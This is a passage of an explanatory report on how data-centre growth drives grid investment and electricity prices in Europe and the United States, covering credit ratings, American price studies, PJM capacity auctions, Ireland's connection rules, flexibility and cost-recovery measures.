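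Clubic links the greater strain on transmission operators to grid reinforcement that data centres do not pay for. For large sites, much of that work is on the high-voltage grid. ENTSO-E notes that new data centres often need tens or hundreds of megawatts at a few points, which strains local transmission capacity. Transmission operators also plan to spend heavily for other reasons. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's, raised its five-year spending plans from €40 billion in 2023 to over €62 billion. Elia, which operates in Belgium and Germany, nearly doubled its five-year plans to €30 billion.

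Distribution operators face a milder version of the same problem. Moody's (2026) expects Fluvius, which runs the local electricity and gas grids in Flanders, to spend more cash than it takes in as it invests in the energy transition. The agency still considers Fluvius low-risk and rates it A3, two steps above the German transmission operator Amprion. The higher rating reflects both the type of grid and the fact that Fluvius belongs to groups of municipalities that guarantee its debts.

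Moody's has changed its outlook for European transmission operators from stable to negative. LNG Journal does not date the change, but its spending figures indicate that it came after 2023. A negative sector outlook means that Moody's expects conditions for lenders to worsen. It does not itself lower any company's rating, and an individual company's outlook can differ. Moody's was still moving individual operators to negative in 2026, including, in June, the Dutch gas transmission operator Gasunie, which connects no data centres (Moody's, *N.V. Nederlandse Gasunie*, 2026).

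A negative outlook can end in a downgrade, as it did for Amprion. Moody's cut the company's rating from Baa1 to Baa2 because of the investment expected in the coming years, then returned the outlook to stable. Amprion plans to invest €42 billion by 2030 and says it needs a rating of at least Baa2 to balance that programme against its funding needs. If the rating fell two more steps, Amprion's debt would no longer be investment grade, and many funds could not buy it.

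A lower rating usually means a higher interest rate on new debt. If Amprion borrowed €20 billion at a rate 0.25 percentage points higher, it would pay €50 million more a year. Shareholders bear that cost until the regulator raises the permitted return, and then customers pay it. In the example grid, raising the return on all €7 billion of assets by 0.25 percentage points would add €17.5 million a year, or about €1 for the household. Bills depend much more on how much the company builds than on small changes in its borrowing costs.

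Regulators can shorten the delay, which reassures lenders but raises customers' bills sooner. Some have raised permitted returns or let companies earn a return on lines still under construction. Austria, Germany, Italy and Portugal base part of what local grid companies may collect on planned spending rather than final accounts, and ACER wants others to do the same. Governments can also invest. The German state bank KfW agreed in early 2026 to buy a quarter of TenneT's German business, which moves part of the financing risk to taxpayers.

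Scope Ratings is less concerned than Moody's. It also expects grid companies' finances to weaken, but says its ratings already allow for this and foresees no extra pressure on those ratings if funding stays on track. About a fifth of the utilities it covers have a negative outlook, and roughly half of those are Nordic. Neither agency suggests that large grid companies are likely to default, but they disagree about how much regulation protects lenders while spending is this high.

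### What else grid companies are building for

Data centres account for only a small part of this spending. ACER cites estimates that Europe's yearly grid investment will double by 2050, to between €75 billion and €100 billion. Customers' total network costs would rise by about half, or nearly double in the most expensive case. The charge per kWh would rise less, because electricity use should grow too. If use also grew by half, the average charge would stay the same under the lower estimate.

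The larger distribution operators in 25 EU countries and Norway have already increased their investment from €23.5 billion in 2021 to €35.3 billion in 2024, and ACER expects it to reach €46.7 billion in 2027. If distribution makes up two thirds of grid investment, the total would reach about €70 billion in 2027, close to the lower estimate for 2050.

Goldman Sachs has a higher estimate, that Europe's power grids need €1.2 trillion to €1.4 trillion between 2026 and 2035, or €120 billion to €140 billion a year. Morris reports it in *Europe's utilities will spend trillions in capex*, an article on the investment blog Bond Vigilantes. The estimates may cover different countries and types of work, so they give a range rather than a trend.

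Beyond Fossil Fuels expects EU grid spending on data centres to total €28.8 billion by 2032, Diário de Notícias reports, an average of €4.8 billion a year. That is 3–4% of Goldman Sachs' yearly figure and 5–6% of the range ACER cites. The estimate assumes that the EU triples its data centre capacity, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. But it may leave out some of the lines that new power plants need to supply the data centres.

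Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity use. Euro2day's *Stasis* reports a Eurelectric forecast that they will make up 28% of the increase in European demand by 2030, which is twice ICIS's estimate and nearly three times the IEA's share for the EU. The other 72% would come from users such as electric cars, heat pumps and industry. Growth in demand is also only one reason to build new grid. Much of the existing grid is decades old and needs replacing, and wind and solar farms are often where the lines are weak.

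Spain is an example of the other causes of grid spending. According to *Red Electrica's outlook downgraded by Moody's, ratings affirmed*, an article on Investing.com, the Spanish transmission operator invested an average of €600 million a year in 2021–23 and €1.1 billion in 2024, and planned €1.4 billion for 2025. After the blackout of April 2025, politicians agreed that the grid had to become more resilient, and Spain has far fewer grid links to its neighbours than the EU's targets require. Moody's gave the company a negative outlook because the extra spending could weaken its finances.

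ACER attributes recent increases in network charges to inflation and investment plans. Belgium's transmission charges for 2024–27 rose by 77%, and Dutch network charges were due to rise by about 11% in 2025. In Ireland, the average household's network charges rose by €8.42 a month in 2024/25.

Data centres may help pay for grid that other users need. In more than 60% of countries, power plants pay little or nothing to use the grid. ACER points out that these plants often pay only a shallow connection charge, although they cause much of the cost. Consumers therefore pay for most of the lines that wind and solar farms need. A data centre is a large consumer, so its network charges cover some of the costs that households would otherwise pay.

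Local effects can be much larger than these continental averages. Dublin has 87% of Ireland's data centre infrastructure, and a single campus there or near Frankfurt can be the main reason for a new substation. In such places, serving data centres can account for well over 3–4% of the grid company's spending.

### Who pays for grid that nobody uses

Some of the expected demand will not arrive. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, looked at 250 projects of more than 100 MW announced worldwide between 2021 and 2024. It expects about half of them to be delayed or never built, according to the Ukrainian trade site Oil Review. In Europe, OpenAI has paused planned investments in the United Kingdom and Norway because of high electricity prices, Euronews reports.

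Other customers pay little if a data centre project fails before the grid company starts building, but they usually pay for the line if it has already been built. Regulators call a line built ahead of firm demand an anticipatory investment. ACER found that once regulators approve such a line, they treat its cost like that of any other. The company still collects its allowed revenue, so if less electricity flows through the grid, the charge per MWh rises. In the example where only half the expected demand arrives, existing customers pay almost €48 million a year more, and the data centres pay the other €52 million of the new cost.

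EU law ties network charges to the costs of an efficient operator, so a regulator can refuse to let a grid company recover wasteful spending. Shareholders would then bear the loss. But if a line looked sensible when the regulator approved it, it is hard to call it wasteful later just because a technology company changed its plans. If regulators often refused such costs, investors would demand a higher return on every new line.

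A half-empty data centre that is charged for the energy it uses pays half of what the grid company expected. If it is charged for its contracted capacity, it pays in full, but usually only for a short time. In most countries with such charges for transmission, customers can change their contracted capacity at least once a year, while the grid company needs decades to recover the cost of the line. Financial guarantees and longer commitments from developers can narrow that gap.

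The loss can also come later, if a data centre closes before the cost of the grid built for it has been recovered. If it closes after ten years, a line with a 40-year life still has three quarters of its cost left to recover, which is nearly €790 million on €1.05 billion of new grid. A deep connection charge would largely avoid this, because the developer would have paid for the reinforcement at the start.

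Regulators sometimes postpone part of a cost so that future users share it. This makes sense if the new demand is only delayed, because today's customers don't pay for capacity that others will use. If the demand never comes, the same customers pay later, plus a further return for the grid company. ACER warns against postponing costs in ways that do not match how customers will use the grid.

In Amsterdam or Frankfurt, where applicants wait years for a connection, another data centre, a factory or a housing development could quickly take up the grid capacity left by a cancelled project. The capacity is more likely to stay unused in a remote area where the line was built only for a single campus.

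The think tank Interface warns in a study, reported in Euronews' *KI-Boom überlastet Europas Stromnetze* (2026), that building data centres of several hundred megawatts would be economically untenable if they did not use their contracted capacity efficiently. The lenders Moody's writes for face less risk than this suggests. Amprion describes its investments as very low-risk in the long term because regulated revenue secures them. Customers provide that revenue, and they keep paying for a line even if the data centre it serves uses little electricity.

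## What studies of American data centres found about bills

TechRadar presented the Moody's warning as a sign that Europe could be next to face price rises that Americans already see. The American evidence also matters because there is more of it. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, against roughly 3% in Europe, and researchers can compare dozens of states with very different numbers of data centres. The findings seem to conflict. Studies of the past decade link growing demand to lower household prices, while forecasts for Texas and auction results from the largest American power market point to higher ones.

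### Evidence that bills fell

Comparing electricity prices between states directly is misleading because developers choose where to build. If they look for cheap electricity, states with many data centres will have low prices even if the data centres did nothing to lower them. If they prefer utilities that can connect them quickly, and those utilities charge more because they spend more on their grids, the comparison will overstate how much data centres raise prices.

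Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, get round this by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highway network. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which usually follow these highways, so states with more miles of planned highway tended to attract more data centres for reasons that should have nothing to do with today's electricity prices. They use the mileage to predict each state's data centre capacity, then test whether households pay less where the prediction is high. They allow for population, economic output and household consumption, and compare states within the same region.

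Using this method, the researchers estimate that a 10% increase in data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. They calculate that capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average residential customer's price by 6%.

The 6% fall is probably an overestimate. It applies the whole decade's estimate to the second half, but the estimate from the 2019–2024 data alone is half as large, which would give a fall of about 3%. The paper also describes the growth behind the 6% as 160%, but the calculation uses a difference of 1.6 in what are in effect logarithms, which means a roughly fivefold increase.

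Highways are also a fairly weak predictor of data centres. The F statistic measures the strength of such a link, and economists usually want it to be at least 10. It is 7.8 for the main estimate, although it is 21.6 for the 2019–2024 estimate. Ordinary margins of error are unreliable when the link is weak, so Watten and colleagues use a test that still works. The test rejects a price rise, but the fall could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.2% for each 10% of capacity.

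That test cannot confirm that highways affect prices only through data centres. Companies also prefer to build warehouses and factories near highways, and demand from those buildings would spread grid costs in the same way. The 1947 plan never changes, so the researchers cannot use it to follow one state over time. Texas, California, New York and Florida contribute almost nothing to the estimate because each counts as its own region.

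Simpler comparisons that follow each state over time and ignore highways find almost no effect. A check on year-to-year changes finds none, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the benefit takes several years to appear. The evidence that data centres did not raise average household prices in this period is much stronger than the evidence that they cut them by several per cent.

Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a non-profit research institute that gets most of its funding from electricity companies, and Bistline works for Watershed, a climate software company. Utilities want to sell more electricity, so the conclusion suits EPRI's funders. However, the paper reports its weak results as well as its strong ones, and most of its price and cost data are public.

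The proposed explanation is that new customers help pay the power system's fixed costs. In the accounts of large American utilities, the costs of generation, transmission and distribution all rose more slowly than demand. Household prices also tended to be lower where businesses used more electricity, which is some evidence against the suspicion that utilities give large users cheap rates at households' expense. These correlations don't show causation.

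An October 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found a similar pattern for electricity demand in general. As *AI for AI* summarises it, prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024, and generally rose where demand shrank. Watten and colleagues object that this does not establish the cause, because high prices can drive customers away. California's prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and the state gained few data centres for its size. In Virginia, where data centres use more than 20% of the electricity, the price rise was close to the national average.

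### Forecasts for Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (November 2026) models what would happen if developers completed 371 data-centre projects in Texas by 2030. The projects have a combined capacity of 38.9 GW and would run at about 90% of that. Existing demand in Texas ranges from 35 to 85 GW. The model finds the cheapest combination of new power plants and lines, using weather from five past years, and then calculates wholesale prices.

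With 2023 weather, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh. The model covers only May to October, when a home using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more each month. Wholesale prices, which rise from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission cause the other 32%. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

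These results assume that companies can add gas plants only where gas plants already stand. If they can also build them beside the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. Nearly all of the saving comes from lower wholesale prices, while the transmission charge falls only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents. But if plants at the new sites cost 25% more to build, bringing in much of the power over new lines is again cheaper in the model.

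The scenario assumes that developers finish every project, which is unlikely. It also includes about 8 GW already in operation, so some of the increase may already be in Texan bills. But building fewer data centres would not reduce the wholesale effect in proportion. A quarter of the capacity adds 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. Once spare generating capacity runs out, prices have to rise enough to pay for new power plants, whether the system needs a few or many.

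The household figure may understate that rise. Texas limits wholesale offers to $5,000 per MWh, and the researchers leave out the part of any modelled price above that limit. If they included it, the increase for 2023 would be $24 to $27 per MWh instead of about $11. When they imitate the way Texas raises prices during shortages, the wholesale part is 0.81 cents for 2023, the year used for the headline figure, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents for the other four years.

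*AI for AI* (September 2026) uses a simpler model that treats Texas as a single market without transmission limits. Data centres add 6 GW of demand a year, and other demand grows by 3% a year. An investor decides how fast to build power plants, knowing that each new plant lowers the price existing plants earn. Wholesale prices rise from $30 per MWh to $46–49 in six years, even though the investor makes the best decision at every step.

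That decision is best for the investor, not for customers. The model assumes that one owner holds all the plants in Texas, who would lose more from a price fall than a competitor with a single plant. It also leaves out income after the sixth year, although a gas plant can run for decades. Both assumptions discourage building. If companies instead kept adding plants at their recent pace, the average price after six years would be only $33.

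The model also holds the price down by assuming that ordinary customers would use about 45% less electricity at $48 than at $30. In research cited by Watten and colleagues, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by only about 1% in the short run. If customers in the model responded that weakly, a shortage of plants would push the price much higher. The $46–49 range is therefore a poor forecast, but the model does show one reason why supply could lag behind demand even when building plants is profitable.

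### Capacity charges in PJM

PJM runs the grid and wholesale market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to Power Magazine. It normally buys capacity three years ahead based on forecast demand, so customers can end up paying for power plants to serve data centres that don't exist yet.

The price of that capacity was $28.92 per MW per day for the year from June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the following year, and the three auctions since then have set prices between $325 and $333.44, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Price caps held all three down. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's simulation put the July 2026 price at $554.72 without the cap.

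Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market, estimates that data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of all charges from the last four auctions (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Most of that money has yet to reach bills, because two of the auctions cover periods that start in June 2027 or later.

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, including capacity and transmission. The monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centres on capacity prices. The difference, about 1.1 cents per kWh, is less than a third of the $38 per MWh increase over a year earlier. The price of energy rose by more than $23 per MWh, and data centres probably caused some of that as well. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring company, says in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that they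 also raise energy and transmission costs.

PJM warns that auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own their plants or have fixed-price contracts. The cause of the price rise is also disputed. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame the design of the auction and estimate that errors in PJM's model will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. Both explanations can be partly right, since prices can rise more from the same growth in demand if the auction is badly designed.

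Higher prices have so far attracted little new supply. In the July auction, PJM bought only 525 MW from new or upgraded plants and fell 6.8 GW short of its requirement. According to New Jersey's report, uncertainty about data centre growth and PJM's own rules is deterring investors. In the previous auction, PJM secured a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to the surge in data centre demand and to supply-chain problems.

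The next auction is due to open on 9 December 2026. State consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to postpone it until data centres are removed from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable. The monitor thinks the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion to customers' costs (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*).

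Some PJM customers also pay for grid infrastructure that serves data centres in other states. Maryland's consumer advocate says PJM's rules assign the state's customers $2 billion of transmission investment needed for data centres, few of which are in Maryland. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years.

### What is left of Moody's American estimate

Moody's estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion a year covers the new power plants that American data centres will need by 2030, but not the power lines. Moody's expects data centres to pay up to $15 billion of this directly by financing plants on their own sites.

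If data centres paid the full $15 billion, $10 billion to $15 billion would remain, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 cents per kWh spread across all American electricity consumption. That is well below the Texas estimate and the capacity cost in PJM. But on-site plants make up only about 30% of the planned capacity, and a proportionate share of the cost would be $8 billion to $9 billion. That would leave $17 billion to $21 billion, some of which data centres would also pay through their electricity bills.

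Neither version measures changes in the price of power from existing plants, and neither does the estimate of Europe's extra spending on gas. The effect on bills can therefore be larger than the cost of the new plants.

### Why the results differ

The studies that found falling prices cover years when the United States had spare capacity. Electricity demand fell by 0.3% a year between 2014 and 2020, then grew by only 1.5% a year until 2024. New data centres could use existing power plants and lines, and their payments helped cover the cost.

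PJM's capacity price shows how quickly this can change. It was very low in the last full year that Watten and colleagues studied, then jumped to $269.92 in June 2025, after their data end. Demand is also growing much faster than before. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres.

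Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. Gas turbine makers have long order backlogs, transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has delayed wind and solar projects. They also warn that prices could rise if utilities build for data centres that never open.

The studies also count different things. The highway study uses the whole household price, including the grid charges that data centres help to pay. The Texas estimate adds up higher wholesale prices and the cost of new transmission, but leaves out data centres' payments towards existing lines. PJM's monitor counts only capacity costs. However, the highway study cannot detect a cost that affects every state equally, such as a higher national gas price, and it has little power to detect costs that spread to neighbouring states, as in Maryland.

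These differences explain part of the gap, but spare capacity explains more of it. Data centres can lower bills for years while there is spare capacity, then raise them once demand catches up with supply.

### How European conditions compare

*A corrida da IA virou uma maratona por energia* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, uses IEA figures to compare the United States and Europe. The table combines some of these figures with estimates from ICIS, Ember, EPRI and PJM.

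| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' share of electricity use, 2024 | 4.5% | About 3% |
| Expected data centre growth, 2024–2030 | 130% | 70% |
| Data centres' share of all demand growth to 2030 | 94% of peak growth in PJM | 14% of growth in yearly consumption |
| Average wholesale price per MWh, May 2026 | $28 | $44 in France, $89 in Germany, $112 in the United Kingdom |

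The American average hides large differences. Energy in PJM cost about $45 per MWh that month, slightly more than in France.

In many American states, one regulated utility owns the power plants and the grid and charges customers its average costs, so a new data centre can spread the fixed costs of both. Most Europeans pay a price for electricity that follows the wholesale market, so a new data centre can spread the cost of the grid but not the fixed costs of power plants in the same way. Watten and colleagues leave companies that only run wires out of their cost comparison, although grid companies in Europe are normally of this kind.

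Texas and PJM resemble Europe more closely because both have competitive wholesale markets. PJM's capacity auction is a useful comparison for Ireland and Britain, which hold similar auctions, but not for countries without them. Its latest price is about $119,000 per MW a year, less than the highest Irish price of €147,580.

Wholesale electricity prices vary by location in Texas and PJM, whereas Britain and France each have a single national price. Olivier Darmouni of HEC Paris business school estimated that data centres could raise regional electricity costs by 20% to 40% in places such as Texas, Virginia, Slough and Paris. In Britain and France, the wholesale market would spread any such increase across the country, so the increase for each customer would be much smaller.

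Gas is far more expensive in Europe than in the United States, so running another gas plant can raise electricity prices more. In the simplified market described earlier, the average price rose by €8 per MWh when gas plants charging €100 set the price in an extra 10% of hours. If they charged €40, which is closer to American conditions, the increase would be only €2. This difference matters most in countries such as Italy and Ireland, and less in France or Spain, where gas sets the price less often.

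European power plants must also buy permits for their carbon emissions. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so a carbon price of €70 per tonne adds about €28 per MWh to its costs. Texas has no such charge, and only some PJM states do. European governments receive much of the money from permits and can use it to offset part of the extra cost to households.

In spare capacity and demand growth, Europe as a whole looks more like the United States before 2025 than like PJM today. Its electricity demand is still below its 2021 level, and ICIS expects data centres to add only about 0.4% a year. By contrast, the 30 GW that PJM expects from data centres equals about a fifth of all the capacity it bought for 2027/28. In the Texas investment model, data centres alone increase demand by nearly 10% in the first year.

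Slow growth gives European power companies more time to build. But the autumn price spikes of 2026 showed that Europe can have spare power over a year and still have too little on a windless evening. European developers also compete with American ones for the same turbines and transformers. Ireland is the clearest exception to the slow growth.

In the Texas model, data centres pay about 30% of the cost of the new transmission, in line with their share of peak demand. They could drop out of this calculation if they all avoided the few peak hours that determine the charge. The household increase would then be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64, with no change in the wholesale price.

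Data centres would pay a larger share under a charge based on energy use than under a peak-based charge, because they would use close to 40% of the electricity in the Texas model. The energy-based charges that many European countries use should therefore help households more than the Texan method does.

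## Connection rules, flexible running and bill relief

Governments can respond to the cost of data centres by reducing it, making data centres pay more of it, or shielding other customers from it. Only reducing the cost leaves the country as a whole better off, because a charge or a subsidy moves it to someone else. Ireland has tried to reduce the cost by requiring new data centres to provide their own power supply.

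### Ireland's connection rules

On 12 December 2025 the Irish regulator, the CRU, ended a pause on new data centre connections that had in effect lasted since 2021. The law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) explains that a site's duties depend on its maximum import capacity, which is the most power it may draw from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, one MVA is close to one MW.

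Sites below 1 MVA are exempt. Those between 1 and 10 MVA need on-site generators that can cover their full capacity. From 10 MVA upwards, a data centre must provide power plants or storage to match its capacity, on site or nearby, with their own grid connection and meter. These plants must sell into the wholesale market, and the data centre cannot draw its full power until they are ready. Nearly all large commercial data centres in Ireland fall into this group, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Data Centre Connections*.

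Every site of 1 MVA or more must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity from Ireland within six years of first drawing power. The CRU does not count wind and solar farms that have had contracts under state support schemes. A new farm can count even if its developer would have built it without a subsidy or a data centre customer.

Take a 100 MW site with a load factor of 0.8. In a year it uses:

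100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 701 GWh

Renewables must supply 80% of that, or 561 GWh. A wind farm that averages 30% of its maximum output produces about 2.6 GWh a year per MW, so the data centre needs roughly 213 MW of new wind power.

The site also needs 100 MW of plants or storage that can run on demand. The rules count only the part of each technology's capacity that the grid operator can rely on in a shortage, an adjustment known as de-rating. If a gas plant counted for 90% of its capacity, the site would need 111 MW of gas. If a battery that runs for a few hours counted for 25%, the site would need 400 MW of batteries. This difference is one reason developers may prefer gas.

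The matching plants should keep a new data centre from making a shortage worse, but they do less to limit its effect on the ordinary wholesale price. In the example, the wind farms produce 64 MW on average while the data centre draws 80 MW. On a still evening, a gas plant, possibly the one next door, has to supply the data centre. The pressure on prices is greatest in the first six years, when the site could use 4.2 TWh before the renewables duty applies in full.

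The CRU also allows the new plants to bid only for one-year capacity contracts, whereas other new plants normally get ten-year contracts. This stops the developer from locking in ten years of capacity payments, funded by other customers, for a plant it had to build anyway. The shorter contracts also make the plant harder to finance.

If a data centre misses its targets, the grid operators can reduce its import capacity or make its supply interruptible. Matheson expects such penalties to be temporary, although the decision does not say so. Operators may hesitate to use them against a working data centre whose wind farm is late because of a planning dispute.

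The rules apply only to applications made after 12 December 2025, which is probably their largest gap. The transmission operator, EirGrid, used projects that already had contracts to forecast that data centres would use 9.4 TWh in 2025 and 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of Irish demand. Actual use in 2025 was about 7.7 TWh, so the forecast may be too high. But most of the growth expected in Ireland over the next decade could still come from sites exempt from the 80% target.

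The rules may not survive in their present form. Friends of the Earth Ireland and two other environmental groups have asked the High Court to quash them, in a case that opened on 17 November. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reports their argument that the CRU broke climate law by not considering whether the policy would push emissions past the state's limits. The CRU replies that its main task is to protect security of supply and that it has no power to impose express emission cuts on data centres, according to HeadTopics' *CRU Defends Data Centre Framework Against Climate Law Challenge*. If the groups win, both the renewables duty and the permission to use gas would end. Wind farm developers would lose out. RTÉ reported that their association had welcomed the policy because it expects new investment.

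### What flexible running could save

Existing and new data centres could also lower costs by using less grid power when electricity is scarce. *Value and enablers of data centre flexibility in Europe* (2026), a study by the think tank Agora Energiewende and the consultancy Deloitte, estimates the savings by simulating the power system of 11 countries in 2035. It compares data centres that never adjust their power use with data centres that run flexibly in one of two ways.

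| | Mandated Flexibility | Open-EU Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| When data centres adjust | Up to 4 hours a day and 120 hours a year, at peak demand | Every day, as far as their operations allow |
| Share of their yearly demand affected | 0.6% | About 20% |
| Effect on power plants | 4 GW fewer thermal plants, mostly gas | 20 TWh less thermal generation a year |
| Saving per year | €500 million | Up to €1.7 billion |

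The occasional cuts affect only 1 TWh a year but save nearly a third as much money as continuous adjustment. They also reduce data centres' contribution to peak demand by 45%, according to Agora Energiewende's *How data centre flexibility can help solve Europe’s grid bottleneck* (2026).

Both savings are small on a household bill. Spread over the 4,100 TWh that ICIS expects Europe to use in 2035, €500 million is about €0.12 per MWh, or 35 cents a year for a household using 2,900 kWh. The €1.7 billion would save the same household about €1.20 a year. The 11 countries use less electricity than Europe as a whole, so the saving there would be somewhat larger.

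The lower estimate also assumes that backup capacity is expensive. It works out at €125,000 per MW a year (€500 million divided by 4 GW), not far below the highest price in Ireland's capacity auctions. In a country with plenty of old plants that can stay open cheaply, avoiding the need for the same capacity would save much less.

However, the model leaves out what flexible running could save on congested lines (note in Kuneman, 2026, *Easing data centre integration in Europe*, Agora presentation). These savings could matter more than those on power plants in places such as Amsterdam and Frankfurt, where the grid is full for only part of the year. A data centre that draws less power when the grid is full can use the existing lines for the rest of the year and help pay for them.

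At least 15 EU countries have begun to offer flexible connection agreements, under which a data centre gets its connection sooner and in return accepts cuts to its power supply when the grid is under stress. The terms differ from country to country, and some do not suit the way data centres work, so the study recommends common templates.

This arrangement has a drawback for other customers, because a data centre that connects five years early also starts buying electricity five years early. If it cuts its use for only 120 hours a year, it adds its full demand to the wholesale market in more than 98% of hours. Flexible agreements therefore hold down network charges and capacity payments more than they hold down the energy part of the bill.

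### Why data centres rarely cut their use

Data centres have several ways to use less grid power for a while, and each suits only some of them:

- They can delay work that is not urgent, such as training an AI model, but not a payment or a web search.
- They can move work to another site, if the company runs several and has room elsewhere.
- They can turn down the cooling briefly, though newer servers heat up faster and leave less time.
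- They can switch to batteries, which many sites would have to install, or to backup generators, which mostly burn fossil fuels.

Companies that run their own fleets of very large sites have the most options for running flexibly. A co-location provider, which rents space to other companies, has far fewer because it does not control its customers' servers. Its contracts also promise a level of service, and missing it is expensive.

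Even a willing operator saves little by cutting its electricity use when prices are high. An 80 MW load that shut down for 120 hours at €300 per MWh would avoid €2.9 million in energy costs. A site that cost €1 billion has to earn €70 million a year to give its investors a 7% return, so the owner will not risk the servers' output for that saving. A power purchase agreement that fixes the price weakens the incentive further.

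LCP Delta's *How to incentivise flexibility in Data Centers* (2026) also identifies rigid contracts, weak incentives and resistance within the industry as barriers. *Data centres and flexibility*, a study by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, likewise finds useful potential that is limited by operational and economic barriers. An earlier connection is a much stronger incentive than cheaper electricity, since a developer facing a seven-year wait can gain years of revenue. But that incentive ends once the site is connected, so the grid company then needs a contract it can enforce.

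Choosing a better location can save money without interrupting any computing. Kuneman puts the cost of a transmission line at €0.3 million to €2 million per kilometre and that of optical fibre at €14,000 to €42,000. Over 100 km, a power line to the data centre would cost at least €30 million, while fibre to a site near the power source would cost at most €4.2 million. Ireland's government adopted this idea in January 2026 with a plan for "green energy parks", where large electricity users would be located near renewable plants, mostly from 2030. The plan will not help much with services that need a very fast response, because they have to stay near their users.

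### Deposits, upfront payments and levies

A deposit can deter developers from applying for grid connections they may never use. If a company loses €1 million on every application it abandons, it has a reason to apply only where it plans to build.

In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem (2025) set out to limit the connection queue to viable projects, so that the others do not hold up those that are ready. GridBeyond's *Ofgem and NESO consult on market reforms* describes three types of financial mechanism under consultation, meant to keep weak projects out of the queue, encourage those already in it to leave and make the rest progress on time. Ofgem is also considering auctions of connection capacity, which would favour technology companies because they can usually outbid factories and housing developers. The government separately wants to move strategically important projects forward (UK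 Government, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*).

These measures mainly concern who gets connected and when. Ofgem's *Demand connections reform update* (2026) adds that the regulator may limit the harm large users do to the grid and could consider rules specifically for data centres. As of June these were still proposals.

A deposit large enough to deter speculation may be far too small to protect other customers. If a grid company spends €80 million on reinforcement for a project that then fails, a forfeited €1 million deposit covers little of the loss. To cover the loss, the developer has to pay for the work in advance or provide a guarantee that lasts until its network charges have repaid the cost.

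An agreement between Duke Energy, an American utility, and large customers including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft uses both methods. According to T&D World's *Duke Energy Reaches Agreement on Data Center Customer Protections in North Carolina*, new large users would make non-refundable upfront payments for equipment that serves only them, such as a substation. They would provide deposits and guarantees for lines that also benefit other customers. The agreement needed approval from the state regulator, which was expected to decide by mid-November.

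It covers customers of 50 MW or more with load factors of at least 80%. A European version would need a different test, because most sites would fall below 80% if the regulator measured load factor against connection capacity. LCP Delta assumes that European data centres used an average of only 37% of their connection capacity in 2024.

Shared lines are the harder part of any such scheme. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that local works are fairly easy to trace to one data centre, while regional upgrades raise the question of who benefits. For example, a line into Frankfurt might serve three data centres, a railway and 50,000 heat pumps. Charging the data centres for all of it or none of it would be unfair, and any division in between depends on assumptions about what the grid company would have built without them.

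A levy avoids that problem because it does not require tracing costs to individual sites. The state charges data centres a fixed amount for each MWh, or for each MW of capacity, and spends the money on lower bills or new supply. The general levy that supports Irish renewables costs a 100 MW site only about €1.20 per MWh at a load factor of 0.8. An additional levy of €10 per MWh on Irish data centres alone would raise about €77 million a year, close to the average yearly cost to households that Fearon estimated for 2015 to 2023.

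Such a levy would not lower the wholesale price unless data centres reduced their demand or the state used the money to add supply. It would also cost the 100 MW site €7 million a year, which could persuade a developer to build in a neighbouring country. Because the electricity markets are connected, households could then lose the levy revenue and still pay part of the price increase.

### The American pledge

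The United States has tried to get companies to accept such costs voluntarily. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), in which "ratepayer" means a utility customer. They promise to build or buy new power supply for their data centres, pay for all the grid upgrades required, and keep paying for both even if they do not use the electricity. They also promise to make backup generators available in a shortage where possible.

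The promise to pay regardless of use would protect other customers from one of the worst outcomes, which is paying for new grid that nobody uses. In the earlier example, where a grid company spends €100 million a year on grid for demand that never arrives, the promise would save the average household €5.80 a year. But the data centre company has to sign a contract before the work starts, and the pledge is not one. The pledge also sets no date by which the new power plants must run. If a data centre opens three years before its power plant, other customers face higher wholesale prices in the meantime.

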